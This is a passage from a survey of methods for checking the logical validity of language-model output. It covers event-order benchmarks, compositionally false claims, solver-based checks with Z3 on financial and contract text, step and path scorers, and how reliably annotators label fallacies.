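To produce a false version, GPT-4o-mini lists the events of the correct summary in chronological order. A program shuffles the list, and GPT-4o-mini writes a new summary from it one event at a time, presenting each event as happening after the previous ones. The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are reversed. The easy version reverses 80% to 90% of the pairs, the medium version 55% to 65% and the hard version 30% to 40%. The "extreme" version stays closest to the correct summary, reversing only 5% to 15%, or three to six of the 45 pairs that ten events form. Annotators checked a sample of 50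 items and found that, at every level, at least 96% of the false versions changed the meaning and at least 98% kept the events intact.

Each scorer compares a summary with its source and gives it a number. The results below are AUC-ROC percentages, where 50 is guessing.

| Scorer | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
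| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, rating the whole summary | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected from its formula. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, which did much better when it read the whole summary than when it checked one claim at a time. With the whole summary, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.23%, the best result among the existing scorers, but it still ranked a false version above a correct one more than a third of the time.

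DoveScore is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. A language model splits the summary into events, such as a resignation, and descriptive facts, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. It checks each one against the source. Then it puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary. The order score is 1 minus the share of pairs on which the two orders disagree. The final score is

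DoveScore = α × (share of events that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts that are correct)

where α is the share of all the facts that are events.

Suppose a summary contains eight events and two descriptive facts, all correct, so that α is 0.8. The eight events form 28 pairs. If the summary reverses 14 of them, its order score is 0.5 and its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, whereas its factual precision is 100%. If it reverses only three pairs, its DoveScore is about 0.91. That is higher than the 0.90 it would get with every event in the right order but one event incorrect, even though reversing a single pair can shift the blame in a story, as with Amy's outing and Mike's violence.

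This may help explain why DoveScore does worst on the extreme versions, where it scores slightly below GPT-4o-mini rating the whole summary. On average, DoveScore beats FActScore by nearly 15 points but beats the whole-summary rating by only one point. DoveScore also addresses only one kind of false connection. The sentence about Mars describes no sequence of events, so DoveScore would treat its two halves as separate facts.

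DoveScore also needs a model that can distinguish the order in which events happened from the order in which a text narrates them, since a truthful story may contain flashbacks. This is still difficult for recent models. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models were worse at identifying before-and-after relations in stories when the events were narrated in reverse. GPT-6-Luna was right about 44% of pairs narrated in chronological order and 28% of reversed pairs. Accuracy fell by 8 to 24 points for the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen models. Some of this drop may come from the order in which the test listed the events, which was hard to separate from the order of narration.

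Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, which are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with models from 2026. The result for FActScore should hold whichever model it uses, because it would still check each claim separately, but the result for rating whole summaries probably depends on the model.

The closest recent evidence comes from *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in summaries of fiction. Half of its 600 test summaries contain errors, drawn from eight types that include wrong order and false causes. On texts of about 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash reached a balanced accuracy of 83%, GPT-5.2-chat 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on good summaries and the accuracy on bad ones, so guessing gets 50%.) These results look better than those on MontageLie, but they pool all eight types,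 and a wrong name or number may be easier to spot than a wrong order.

### When the most prominent part is true

Checkers can also make mistakes when they have the complete claim and all the evidence. They may confirm the most obvious part of a claim and stop there. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested this with claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. One chart compares an image-recognition model with a baseline at several noise levels. At one level, the model scores about 0.37 and the baseline about 0.22. The false claim is that the model has a similar lead at most noise levels. A checker that looks only at that one level will find the comparison correct, but the rest of the chart doesn't support the generalisation.

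The researchers call such claims compositionally infeasible. The evidence supports the most prominent part of the claim but contradicts another, and often a reader can see the contradiction only by combining several pieces of evidence. To produce them, GPT-5-mini took a true claim and drew a three-layer graph: five facts stated directly in the source, three relations among those facts, and three conclusions from the relations. It then altered one relation or conclusion, left the five facts unchanged, and wrote a false claim to match. One of the researchers checked all 685 results and kept 583; most of those discarded were ambiguous. A second checker would have made the labels more reliable.

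Earlier benchmarks usually make a claim false by changing one obvious detail, such as a number or a name. The next table compares the two kinds of false claim, averaging results across trials, tables and charts.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Compositionally infeasible claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.8% | 93.0% | 86.3% |
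| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 82.9% | 87.6% | 69.5% |

All eight commercial models in the study rejected fewer of the compositionally infeasible claims in all three areas. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts, from 87.3% to 60.6%. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell by only 2 to 5.4 points, and the 2-point drop on tables is within the margin of error. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected many true claims, including nearly half of those about charts, so some of their apparent skill at catching false claims may come from a general tendency to reject.

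Liu, Rao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash stricter and more lenient instructions. The strict version told it to reject a claim if any part lacked support. With this version, Gemini caught more false claims but also rejected more true ones, and its results moved close to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling Gemini to first split each claim into smaller ones made the strict version stricter and the lenient version more lenient, but did not make Gemini better at telling true claims from false ones. This is discouraging for claim-level scoring, because splitting a claim is the usual remedy for a checker that overlooks part of it.

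In a further experiment, giving the models a list of the relevant facts brought no consistent improvement. Giving them the relations among those facts helped, and adding the conclusions brought nearly perfect results on clinical trials and tables. The models apparently had the facts they needed but failed to combine them. A scorer that only verifies a text's individual facts also skips the step of combining them.

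Human annotators can overlook parts of a text too. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summaries that people had labelled faithful to their sources. Depending on the dataset, between 2% and 40% of these contained at least one sentence that all five language-model judges rated unfaithful. A manual review confirmed that some of these sentences were real errors. Scorers are usually tested against human labels, so a scorer that catches such errors may get a lower result for doing so.

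### How often models make these errors unprompted

Planted errors show that claim-by-claim scorers can give full marks to false links and reordered events, but not how often models make such errors without being asked to. LOREFACT instructed GPT-4o to get every planted sentence wrong. Annotators also labelled links that GPT-4o added on its own, but the published totals combine these with the planted ones. *InFi-Check* (2026), a fact-checking dataset, has a category for reversed logical relations, but those errors were also planted.

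Studies of natural output seldom count faulty links between claims separately. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 real exchanges between people and 25 language models. It sorts errors into three categories, depending on whether they conflict with known facts, the user's input or the context. A false "because" would presumably fall into the first category, along with wrong dates and names.

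The closest thing to a measured rate comes from *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), in which experts marked the errors in 4,000 Arabic answers from a small model, Fanar-1-9B. Of the 2,419 errors, about 27 (1.1%) were logical inconsistencies, a class that covers conclusions that do not follow, self-contradictions and denials of true relations. That is fewer than one per hundred answers, but the questions were factual and the answers averaged about 31 words, which leaves little room for an argument. The experts counted wrong causes as factual errors, and the study gives no separate figure for them.

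Two small medical studies add a little evidence. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, 2 of 31 summaries listed events in the wrong order. With so few summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations, including one minor causal error, in summaries drafted with AI at a Japanese hospital.

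The study of doctors' calls also shows why such errors are hard to count. In one call, the doctors mentioned that a patient had a history of cirrhosis and an altered mental state. The model's summary added a diagnosis that nobody had made during the call, hepatic encephalopathy, which is a brain disorder that liver disease can cause. The raters labelled inferences like this as hallucinations but did not report them as inaccurate. Anyone counting faulty links would first have to decide whether a reasonable but unstated inference is an error.

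The missing rate also matters to anyone using a link checker on ordinary text. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false links and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. On LOREFACT, where 78% of the links are false, about 97% of its flags would be correct. If only 5% of the links in ordinary answers are false, about 32% of its flags would be correct, because sound links would outnumber false ones 19 to 1.

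## Can formal logic or step-by-step checking measure validity?

LoRe-Factcheck and similar tools search for evidence that a stated link is true. Validity can be tested without evidence, because it depends only on whether the conclusion could be false if the premises were true. Logicians have exact tests for this, and computers run them quickly. It is harder to translate an ordinary paragraph into a form these tests can use.

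### Translating an argument into formulas

One example is the argument "If the girder is cracked, the city closes the bridge. The city has closed the bridge. So the girder is cracked." If C stands for "the girder is cracked" and B for "the city has closed the bridge", the premises are C → B (read "if C, then B") and B, and the conclusion is C. C and B can each be true or false, so there are four possible cases.

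| C (cracked) | B (closed) | C → B | Both premises true? | Conclusion true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | yes |
| true | false | false | no | yes |
| false | true | true | yes | no |
| false | false | true | no | no |

In the third case the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. The city may have closed the bridge to repaint it.

A program called a solver runs the same search without listing every case. It takes the premises and the denial of the conclusion (here C → B, B and not-C) and looks for a way to make them all true at once. Any way it finds is a counterexample, and if it proves there is none, the argument is valid. Z3, a widely used solver, also handles arithmetic, so it can check arguments that involve sums and dates.

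The solver's answer is reliable only if the formulas translate the argument correctly. If the first sentence had been "The city closes the bridge only if the girder is cracked", the formula would be B → C and the argument would be valid. A translator that confuses "if" with "only if" would therefore reverse the verdict, and the solver would not detect the mistake. Kekatos and colleagues call the result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

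Some sentences have more than one correct translation. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book", which has two readings:

∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

On the first reading, each student read at least one book, but not necessarily the same one, and on the second, they all read the same book. If the argument concludes that the students have a book in common, it is valid only on the second reading. Clark and Katz cite audits of translation datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

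Clark and Katz's own program uses a hand-written grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence, and the Z3 solver then checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The program abstains when it cannot complete the search. When they used it to filter formulas before solving reasoning problems, every answer from a formula that passed was correct, though this excludes the problems on which the program abstained. Feedback from the program raised the rate at which models repaired rejected formulas from 4.8% to 22.8%, and showing them the closest acceptable reading raised it to 62.6%.

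Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that published accuracies for translating text into logic are not comparable, partly because researchers set the task up differently and partly because popular test sets contain wrong answers. Many studies also grade a translation by whether the solver reaches the right verdict, which can happen by luck even when the formula is wrong. Brunello and colleagues find, however, that the strongest reasoning models translate well when given the vocabulary in advance. Without it, a model must choose whether to represent "passed some exam" as a property of a student or as a relation between a student and an exam. Either can be correct, but only the relation makes it possible to specify the exam in a later sentence.

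### When the premises are explicit

Formal checking has worked best on company accounts, where the premises are published figures and the inferences are sums. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, check numerical answers to questions such as what Apple's total operating expenses were in its 2025 financial year. VeriFin finds the relevant figures in the machine-readable part of the company's filing. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a standard definition, without using the model's answer. For the Apple question, it gives Z3 these constraints, in millions of dollars:

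(x₁ = 34,550) ∧ (x₂ = 27,601) ∧ (v = x₁ + x₂) ∧ (|v − a| ≤ 0.5)

Here x₁ is research and development, x₂ is selling and administration, v is the correct total and a is the model's answer. The 0.5 allows for rounding. The correct total, 62,151, satisfies every constraint. VeriFin rejects an answer of 61,151 because it cannot satisfy them all. VeriFin abstains if it cannot establish a figure or a formula.

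Hall and colleagues tested this on 600 questions. VeriFin gave verdicts on 92 wrong answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and accepted none of them, whereas four other methods accepted between 6 and 92. The survey by Kekatos and colleagues reports this as 600 incorrect claims, but 600 is the number of questions. The published counts imply that, across six models, VeriFin rejected all 1,375 wrong answers on which it gave a verdict.

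The benefit is smaller when the model being checked is better. GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 questions wrong, and the other methods each accepted at most one of those wrong answers. VeriFin rejected all three, but it also rejected 37 correct answers. Hall and colleagues traced some of these false rejections to errors made before the solver ran. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct answer for 2025 with figures for 2026.

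VeriFin compares the model's final number with its own calculation and does not check the model's argument either, so a correct total passes even if the explanation makes no sense.

Loan agreements are a harder test because the rules are in words. A clause might say that a company's debt must not exceed three times its earnings. In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) trained small models to translate such clauses into formulas, which Z3 then applies to each new set of accounts. On 143 clauses, the formulas answered 92.6% to 96.8% of questions correctly, depending on the model. Before training, one of these models answered only 64.8% correctly when working directly from the clause. That model's formulas also caught 95.6% to 99.7% of the errors in other models' answers, but wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct ones.

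Even so, some wrong translations passed every test. Over three training runs, 397 formulas gave the right result on every test case, but Z3 proved that 50 of them (about one in eight) differed from the reference formula. Nearly all of these applied a rule before it took effect, and no test case covered those dates. The reference formulas came from two language models rather than lawyers. Hall and Eiers kept only the clauses the two models agreed on, which probably made the test easier than one built from randomly chosen clauses.

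Without a reference formula, one can check whether two translators produce equivalent formulas. Agreement is better evidence of a correct translation when the translators are less likely to share mistakes. Two training runs of the same model produced equivalent formulas for 132 clauses, but 19 of these differed from the reference in some cases. Models from different families agreed on only 78% to 79% of clauses, but where they agreed, at least 99.9% of their answers were correct.

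Formal checking works best on mathematical proofs. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a stated rule. Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant to prove.

### Premises that nobody states

Everyday arguments leave out much more. "Today is Monday, so the museum is closed" has one stated premise, and a solver given only that premise will find a counterexample, such as a Monday when the museum is open. But any listener understands that the speaker is assuming the museum closes on Mondays, and adding that premise makes the argument valid.

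A translator putting an argument into formal logic has to decide whether to add unstated premises, and can make any argument valid by adding the right one. If an argument has premises P and conclusion Q, adding "if P, then Q" makes it valid. "The senator has three children, so her plan will cut hospital waiting times" becomes valid with the extra premise "if the senator has three children, her plan will cut hospital waiting times". The argument is still bad, but its fault is now a false premise instead of an invalid inference.

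A program that adds no missing premises will therefore fail almost every everyday argument, while one that adds whatever is needed will pass them all. A sensible policy is somewhere in between, perhaps adding only premises that the speaker would accept and the audience already believes. But choosing those premises requires a judgement about people, which the rules of logic do not supply. Two benchmarks with different policies could give the same essay very different validity scores, even if both used the same solver and translated the essay correctly.

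Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, used strict logic to relabel 400 examples from an existing dataset of real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage with a hypothesis that the passage entails, contradicts or leaves open. The relabelling changed 109 labels, 71 of them from "entailed" to "neutral". In one example, the passage says that the recipient may use the information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer might well conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but strictly this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

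Even with written guidelines, two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels (kappa = 0.63). They mostly disagreed about whether the passage established the hypothesis by itself or needed a further assumption.

Wang and colleagues then extended the dataset to 610 examples and compared three ways of labelling them. In the first, a model labelled each example directly. In the other two, the model translated the passage and hypothesis into formulas, and then either the model or the Z3 solver determined the label.

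| Model | Model answers directly | Model judges the formulas | Z3 judges the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

With three of the five models, the solver scored no higher than the 48% that would come from always giving the most common label. Z3's deductions from its input are correct, so these errors come from the translation or from code that did not run. The models were instructed to write out the assumptions that contracts normally rely on, and they sometimes invented assumptions. For example, when translating a clause about returning materials on request, one model added rules that were not in the text, about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract.

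These results qualify the common reply that formal checks work well for contracts. The checks work well for clauses that set a numerical limit on reported figures, but the meaning of a confidentiality clause depends far more on what the parties take for granted.

Wang and colleagues suggest using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict from "neutral" to "entailed". A lawyer can then decide whether to accept them. For the museum argument, the solver would return the assumption that the museum closes on Mondays. This is more useful than a pass or a fail because it gives the reader a specific statement to dispute.

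However, many good arguments should be left deductively invalid, like the doctor's inference from a fever to an infection. A solver will reject the conclusion that a drug will save future patients whether the evidence is three large trials or one patient who recovered. Adding the premise that whatever works in three large trials always works would make the argument from the trials valid, but that premise is false.

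### Checking one step at a time

Step checkers skip the translation and have a language model label each step of a written solution as following from the earlier ones or not. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions two early examples, ROSCOE and ReCEval, both from 2023, which assess properties such as whether steps are correct, informative and consistent with one another. ProcessBench, from 2024, tests only whether a checker can find the earliest mistake in a solution to a mathematics problem.

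Stopping at the first mistake avoids an awkward question about the later steps. Suppose a model writes:

1. A coat costs £80, so after a 25% discount it costs £60.
2. The shop then raises the price by 25%, so it costs £80 again.
3. Another shop sells the coat for £78, so the other shop is cheaper.

Step 2 is wrong, because 25% of £60 is £15 and the new price is £75. Step 3 follows from step 2, but its conclusion is false. A checker that tests whether each step follows from the ones before it will pass steps 1 and 3 and give a score of 2/3, while one that tests whether each step is correct will pass only step 1 and give a score of 1/3. Only the first score measures validity, so anyone comparing two step checkers needs to know what each one tests.

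Small error rates also add up over long arguments. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 64% of sound 20-step arguments.

Most of what a mathematical step relies on is already written down. In a legal or political argument, a step checker has to fill in the missing premises, as someone translating the argument into formal logic does. But the checker doesn't have to write down what it has assumed, which makes its verdict harder to challenge.

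The contract experiment gives some idea of how language models judge inferences outside mathematics. Wang and colleagues told the models to base their verdicts on running the Z3 solver, but the models often reported that a hypothesis followed from or contradicted the passage when Z3 found neither. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding the cases in which Qwen's code was invalid lowers its rate to 28.6%.

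Yet all five models matched the human labels more often than Z3 did, probably because they relied on the contract's wording when their own formulas were faulty. That makes their verdicts more accurate, but a reader who sees a formula next to a verdict will assume that the formula produced the verdict. A step checker has a similar limit, since it checks only the written steps, which may differ from the process that produced the answer.

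### Looking for a path from question to answer

LogicScore, Yan and colleagues' tool, looks for a chain of statements connecting the question to the answer. One of their questions is who owns the record label of the guitarist who performed on the *Top Gun* theme. A model answered that Steve Stevens played the guitar, that he released an album called *Atomic Playboys*, and that Warner Bros. Records is based in Burbank and is a subsidiary of Warner Music Group. Its final answer was Warner Music Group, but nothing in the explanation connects Stevens or his album to Warner Bros. Records.

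To detect such gaps, a language model splits the answer into propositions and reduces each to two entities and a relation, such as "Stevens – released – *Atomic Playboys*". The program starts from the correct answer, which it takes from the benchmark's answer key. It moves to any proposition that mentions that entity, then to another that shares an entity with that one, until it reaches something named in the question or runs out of propositions. LogicScore then computes three measures:

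Completeness = 1 if the search finds a path, and 0 otherwise

Essentiality = propositions on the path ÷ all propositions, or 0 if there is no path

Determinateness = 1 if another model, given only the question and the long answer, arrives at the same short answer, and 0 otherwise

In the record-label example, the search goes from Warner Music Group to Warner Bros. Records and stops, so Completeness and Essentiality are both 0. Determinateness is probably 1, because a reader can easily guess which company the answer refers to. If the model had added that Warner Bros. Records released *Atomic Playboys*, the path would contain four propositions and only the one about Burbank would be outside it, so Essentiality would be 4/5.

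Yan and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Pro had an attribution precision of 92.85%, meaning that the evidence supported nearly all of its cited claims, but an Essentiality of only 35.11%. In their main results, the same model's Essentiality was somewhat higher, from 39.0% to 53.9% on three sets of questions. The gap between precision and Essentiality is large either way, but Essentiality falls both when a link is missing and when an answer contains extra sentences, so the gap does not mean that more than half of Gemini's reasoning was faulty.

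The published averages make it possible to separate how often answers contain a complete path from how many of their propositions are on it. On the MuSiQue questions, Gemini-3-Pro's answers contained a complete path 59.2% of the time and had an average Essentiality of 39.0%. Dividing 39.0 by 59.2 shows that, when there was a path, about 66% of the propositions were on it. Claude 4.5 produced a complete path more often, in 63.9% of answers, but its Essentiality was only 27.1% because just 42% of the propositions in those answers were on the path. On another question set, HotpotQA, the very small Qwen3-1.7B had a higher Essentiality than Gemini-3-Pro (50.1% versus 39.7%), although it produced a complete path less often.

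The propositions off the path may include definitions, dates or warnings as well as padding. If Stevens had later moved to a different label, saying so would lower the answer's Essentiality, even though a careful reader would want to know which label the question meant. Optimising a model for this measure could teach it to leave out qualifications.

A more basic problem with Completeness is that two statements can share an entity without one following from the other. Suppose the answer had said that Stevens once played at a party for Warner Bros. Records, and that Warner Music Group owns Warner Bros. Records. The search would find a path through the shared names, and Completeness would be 1, even though playing at a company's party does not make that company Stevens's record label. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a path does not prove validity.

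On 100 sampled answers, the program's Essentiality scores correlated with human ratings at 0.86 and 0.94 on two datasets, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 for a language model that rated the answers directly. But the program needs the correct answer in advance and a question that one chain of facts can settle, so it could not score an essay on rent control.

### Combining verdicts with a formula

Other systems still check claims separately but combine the results with a more informative rule than an average. *FactReasoner* uses probability, starting each claim at even odds of being true and each retrieved source at a 99% chance of being reliable, then updating the claim's odds with each source. In one example, a source entails the claim with probability 0.8, which multiplies the odds by about 3.9. Another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which multiplies them by 0.12 and brings them to 0.47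 to 1, a probability of 0.32. When a third source contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59.

This is a sensible way to handle sources that disagree, but FactReasoner never connects one claim in the answer to another, so wrongly joining two claims with "because" still doesn't affect the result.

*TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) represents connections between claims. A language model splits a compound statement into parts and writes a formula that joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The program then checks each part and uses the formula to work out whether the whole statement is true. This handles "and" well, because "The policy reduced unemployment and raised wages" counts as true only if both parts are, whereas an average would give it half marks if only one part were true.

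"If" is harder, because the program treats "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", which matches the C → B column in the bridge table. This means "If the city painted the bridge blue, traffic fell" counts as true if the city never painted the bridge, or if it did and traffic fell for some other reason. The formula depends only on whether each part is true, so it cannot express that one part is a reason for the other.

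The full system also did poorly on a benchmark of short political statements, where it answered "uncertain" about 82% of the time. Its accuracy was 49.5% with those answers counted as "false" and 52.0% with them counted as "true". BERT, a much older and smaller model trained on the benchmark's own labels, reached 65.2%. Gaddam and colleagues mainly blame poor evidence retrieval, so the result is weak evidence about the formulas themselves.

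### Valid arguments that mislead

Even with a perfect translation into formal logic and a perfect solver, some bad arguments would still pass. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example with one true premise, that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. It follows that tariffs will rise by 10% for France or for some other European country, because "A or B" is true whenever A is, so the argument is sound. But a reader will infer that other countries might face the increase, which the premise gives no reason to believe.

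Other valid steps cause similar problems. From the same premise, standard logic allows the conclusion "if interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will rise by 10%", because a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. Most people would take this to mean that lower interest rates would prevent the increase.

Chan and colleagues point out that people constantly make reasonable inferences that are not valid. For example, people told that a central bank may raise interest rates infer that it may also leave them unchanged. A checker that rejected any conclusion suggesting something the premises do not entail would reject this inference, so it would be of little use.

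They propose asking a language model to list what readers are likely to infer from a claim, checking each inference by logic, and scoring the claim by the share that pass. This could catch the sentence about tariffs if the model lists the right inference. But the score is again an average, so one serious falsehood may barely lower it.

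## Can fallacies be counted reliably?

Validity is a poor test of everyday arguments, because some valid arguments mislead and most good ones are not valid. A much older approach is to look for fallacies, which are recognised types of faulty argument, such as attacking the speaker instead of the claim. Philosophers have listed them since Aristotle, who named 13. If a program could find fallacies in a model's answers, a benchmark could report the number per hundred answers without anyone having to translate the arguments into logic. But the count would depend on labelling the fallacies correctly, and people often disagree about the labels.

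### What a fallacy label asserts

A writer commits an ad hominem fallacy when they argue against a claim by criticising whoever made it, and the criticism is not a good reason to reject the claim. The wording usually shows whether the writer is criticising a person, but whether the criticism is relevant depends on the situation. "He has two convictions for fraud, so don't believe him" is a poor reply to a mathematical proof, which anyone can check without trusting its author, but a good reply to a man selling shares in a mine that nobody else has seen.

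Similarly, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, object to treating every appeal to emotion as a fallacy, because an emotion can be justified, like the fear of someone whose house is burning.

Whether an argument is fallacious often depends on a fact missing from the text. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the argument that a candidate is unsuitable because a friend of his was involved in scandals. Its unstated assumption that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate is usually wrong. But if the candidate had given that friend a public job after learning of the scandals, the same sentence would be a fair criticism.

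Textbooks commonly defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin criticized this definition, which does not fit the textbooks' own examples. A circular argument, for instance, is valid. Hamblin proposed studying fallacies as faults in a dialogue, where it matters what each speaker has already accepted. On this view, a circular argument fails because it relies on something the other person has not accepted.

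Benchmarks have the same problem. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this definition would count a doctor's inference from a fever to an infection as a fallacy, along with nearly every forecast. It would also exclude circular reasoning, which *MAFALDA* lists as a type of fallacy.

### Working through an appeal to authority

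Douglas Walton, another philosopher, offered a more practical way to handle context. He collected argument schemes, templates for common kinds of everyday argument, and gave each a set of critical questions. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) puts the number of schemes at about 60. An argument that fits a scheme gives its conclusion some support, but a bad answer to one of the questions can remove that support.

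The scheme for expert opinion is roughly that E is an expert in a field, E says that A is true, and A belongs to that field, so A is plausibly true. An invented example is "Professor Lind, an engineer, says the Mill Street bridge can carry lorries. So it can." Walton's six questions for this scheme are simplified below, each with an answer that would weaken the argument.

| Critical question | An answer that would weaken the argument |
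|---|---|
| How good an expert is she? | She last worked as an engineer thirty years ago |
| Does the claim belong to her field? | She specialises in aircraft engines |
| What exactly did she say? | She said the bridge could carry lorries after repairs |
| Is she trustworthy? | A haulage firm is paying her to say it |
| Do other experts agree? | Two inspectors have reported cracks in a main girder |
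| What evidence does she have? | She has not seen an inspection report since 2015 |

If all six questions have good answers, the passage is a reasonable argument, but if she specialises in aircraft engines, a textbook would call it an appeal to irrelevant authority. The wording is the same in both cases, so a program that sees only the passage cannot determine which label is right.

The critical questions turn a vague accusation into facts that somebody can look up, but a benchmark still needs a rule for questions that nobody can answer. Papadopulos and colleagues describe a 2023 dataset by Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence that labels an argument fallacious when its critical questions have no successful answer. Under a strict version of this rule, the sentence about Professor Lind would count as fallacious simply because it is short. Walton's schemes also cover only some of the fallacies on the usual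 lists, so a count based on them would be incomplete.

### Do annotators agree on the labels?

Much of the work on automatic detection uses LOGIC, a dataset that Jin, Lalwani and colleagues (2022) published in *Logical Fallacy Detection*. It has 2,449 short examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly from student quizzes. Faulty generalisation is the most common type, at 18%, and equivocation the rarest, at 2%. In one example, the speaker believes in ghosts because a professor with a doctorate in astronomy said they were real. Readers can answer Walton's question about the expert's field from the text alone, which makes this example much easier than the one about the bridge.

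The best program in that study had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 58.8%. Choosing labels at random scored 12.0%, and GPT-3 scored 12.2% without any training on the data.

LOGIC contains only fallacies. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) therefore uses it only to test whether a program can name a fallacy's type. A program that labeled every sentence a fallacy would lose no marks for it on LOGIC.

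Fallacy types also differ between datasets. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) tests its method on five datasets that together have 29 types. *CoCoLoFa* (2024), which introduces a dataset of news comments, notes that datasets can give the same fallacy name different definitions. Papadopulos and colleagues point out that the class for hasty generalisations in LOGIC also contains slippery slopes.

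Helwe and colleagues built MAFALDA, a benchmark that groups 23 types of fallacy into appeals to emotion, fallacies of credibility and fallacies of logic. They took 200 texts from earlier datasets and relabeled them from scratch, discussing each text together for an average of 12 minutes. The new labels resembled the old ones in 71.5% of the texts. Some of the difference comes from the new list of types, but the researchers also found fallacies in texts where the earlier annotators had found none.

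MAFALDA also allows more than one correct label for a passage. One of its texts argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. A reader could call this a false cause, or could say that a past win does help a candidate but the argument ignores everything else that matters. MAFALDA accepts both readings, and 65 of its marked passages have at least two acceptable labels.

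The next table gives agreement figures for several datasets. The first four rows come from Helwe and colleagues' review of earlier work, and the last comes from *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025). The agreement statistics alpha and gamma can be read like kappa, but gamma also accounts for where each annotator marked the text.

| Task | Types | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
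| Ad hominem attacks in online debates | 1 | kappa 0.79 |
| Reddit comments, checking for one type at a time | 8 | kappa 0.52 |
| US presidential debates | 6 | alpha 0.46 to 0.60 |
| Propaganda techniques in news articles | 18 | gamma 0.26, or 0.60 after discussion |
| The 2025 dataset | 20 | gamma 0.62 for location, 0.54 for type |

People agree fairly well when they look for one clearly defined type of fallacy. With longer lists, discussion improves agreement, but only to a limited extent. Two experts labeled the 2025 dataset over several rounds, correcting slips and keeping the disagreements that remained after discussion. Their best agreement on fallacy types stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 across rounds.

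Some of this disagreement would not affect a count. If one annotator calls the argument about the primary a false cause and another calls it an oversimplification, both count one fallacy. Other disagreements would change the count. In the CoCoLoFa study, one expert labelled the phrase "That's what democracy is about" in a comment as a fallacy. The other thought the writer was explaining what they meant by democracy, which would make the count zero.

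Generating arguments to contain a chosen fallacy avoids some of these disagreements. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) introduces LoFa, a set of 19,492 machine-written fallacious arguments for testing whether models resist them. A checking model rejects any argument that does not clearly show the intended fallacy, and the generator tries again until one passes. The checker's judgments matched those of a five-expert panel over 95% of the time. But this procedure filters out the borderline cases that make real text hard to label.

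### How well do programs find fallacies?

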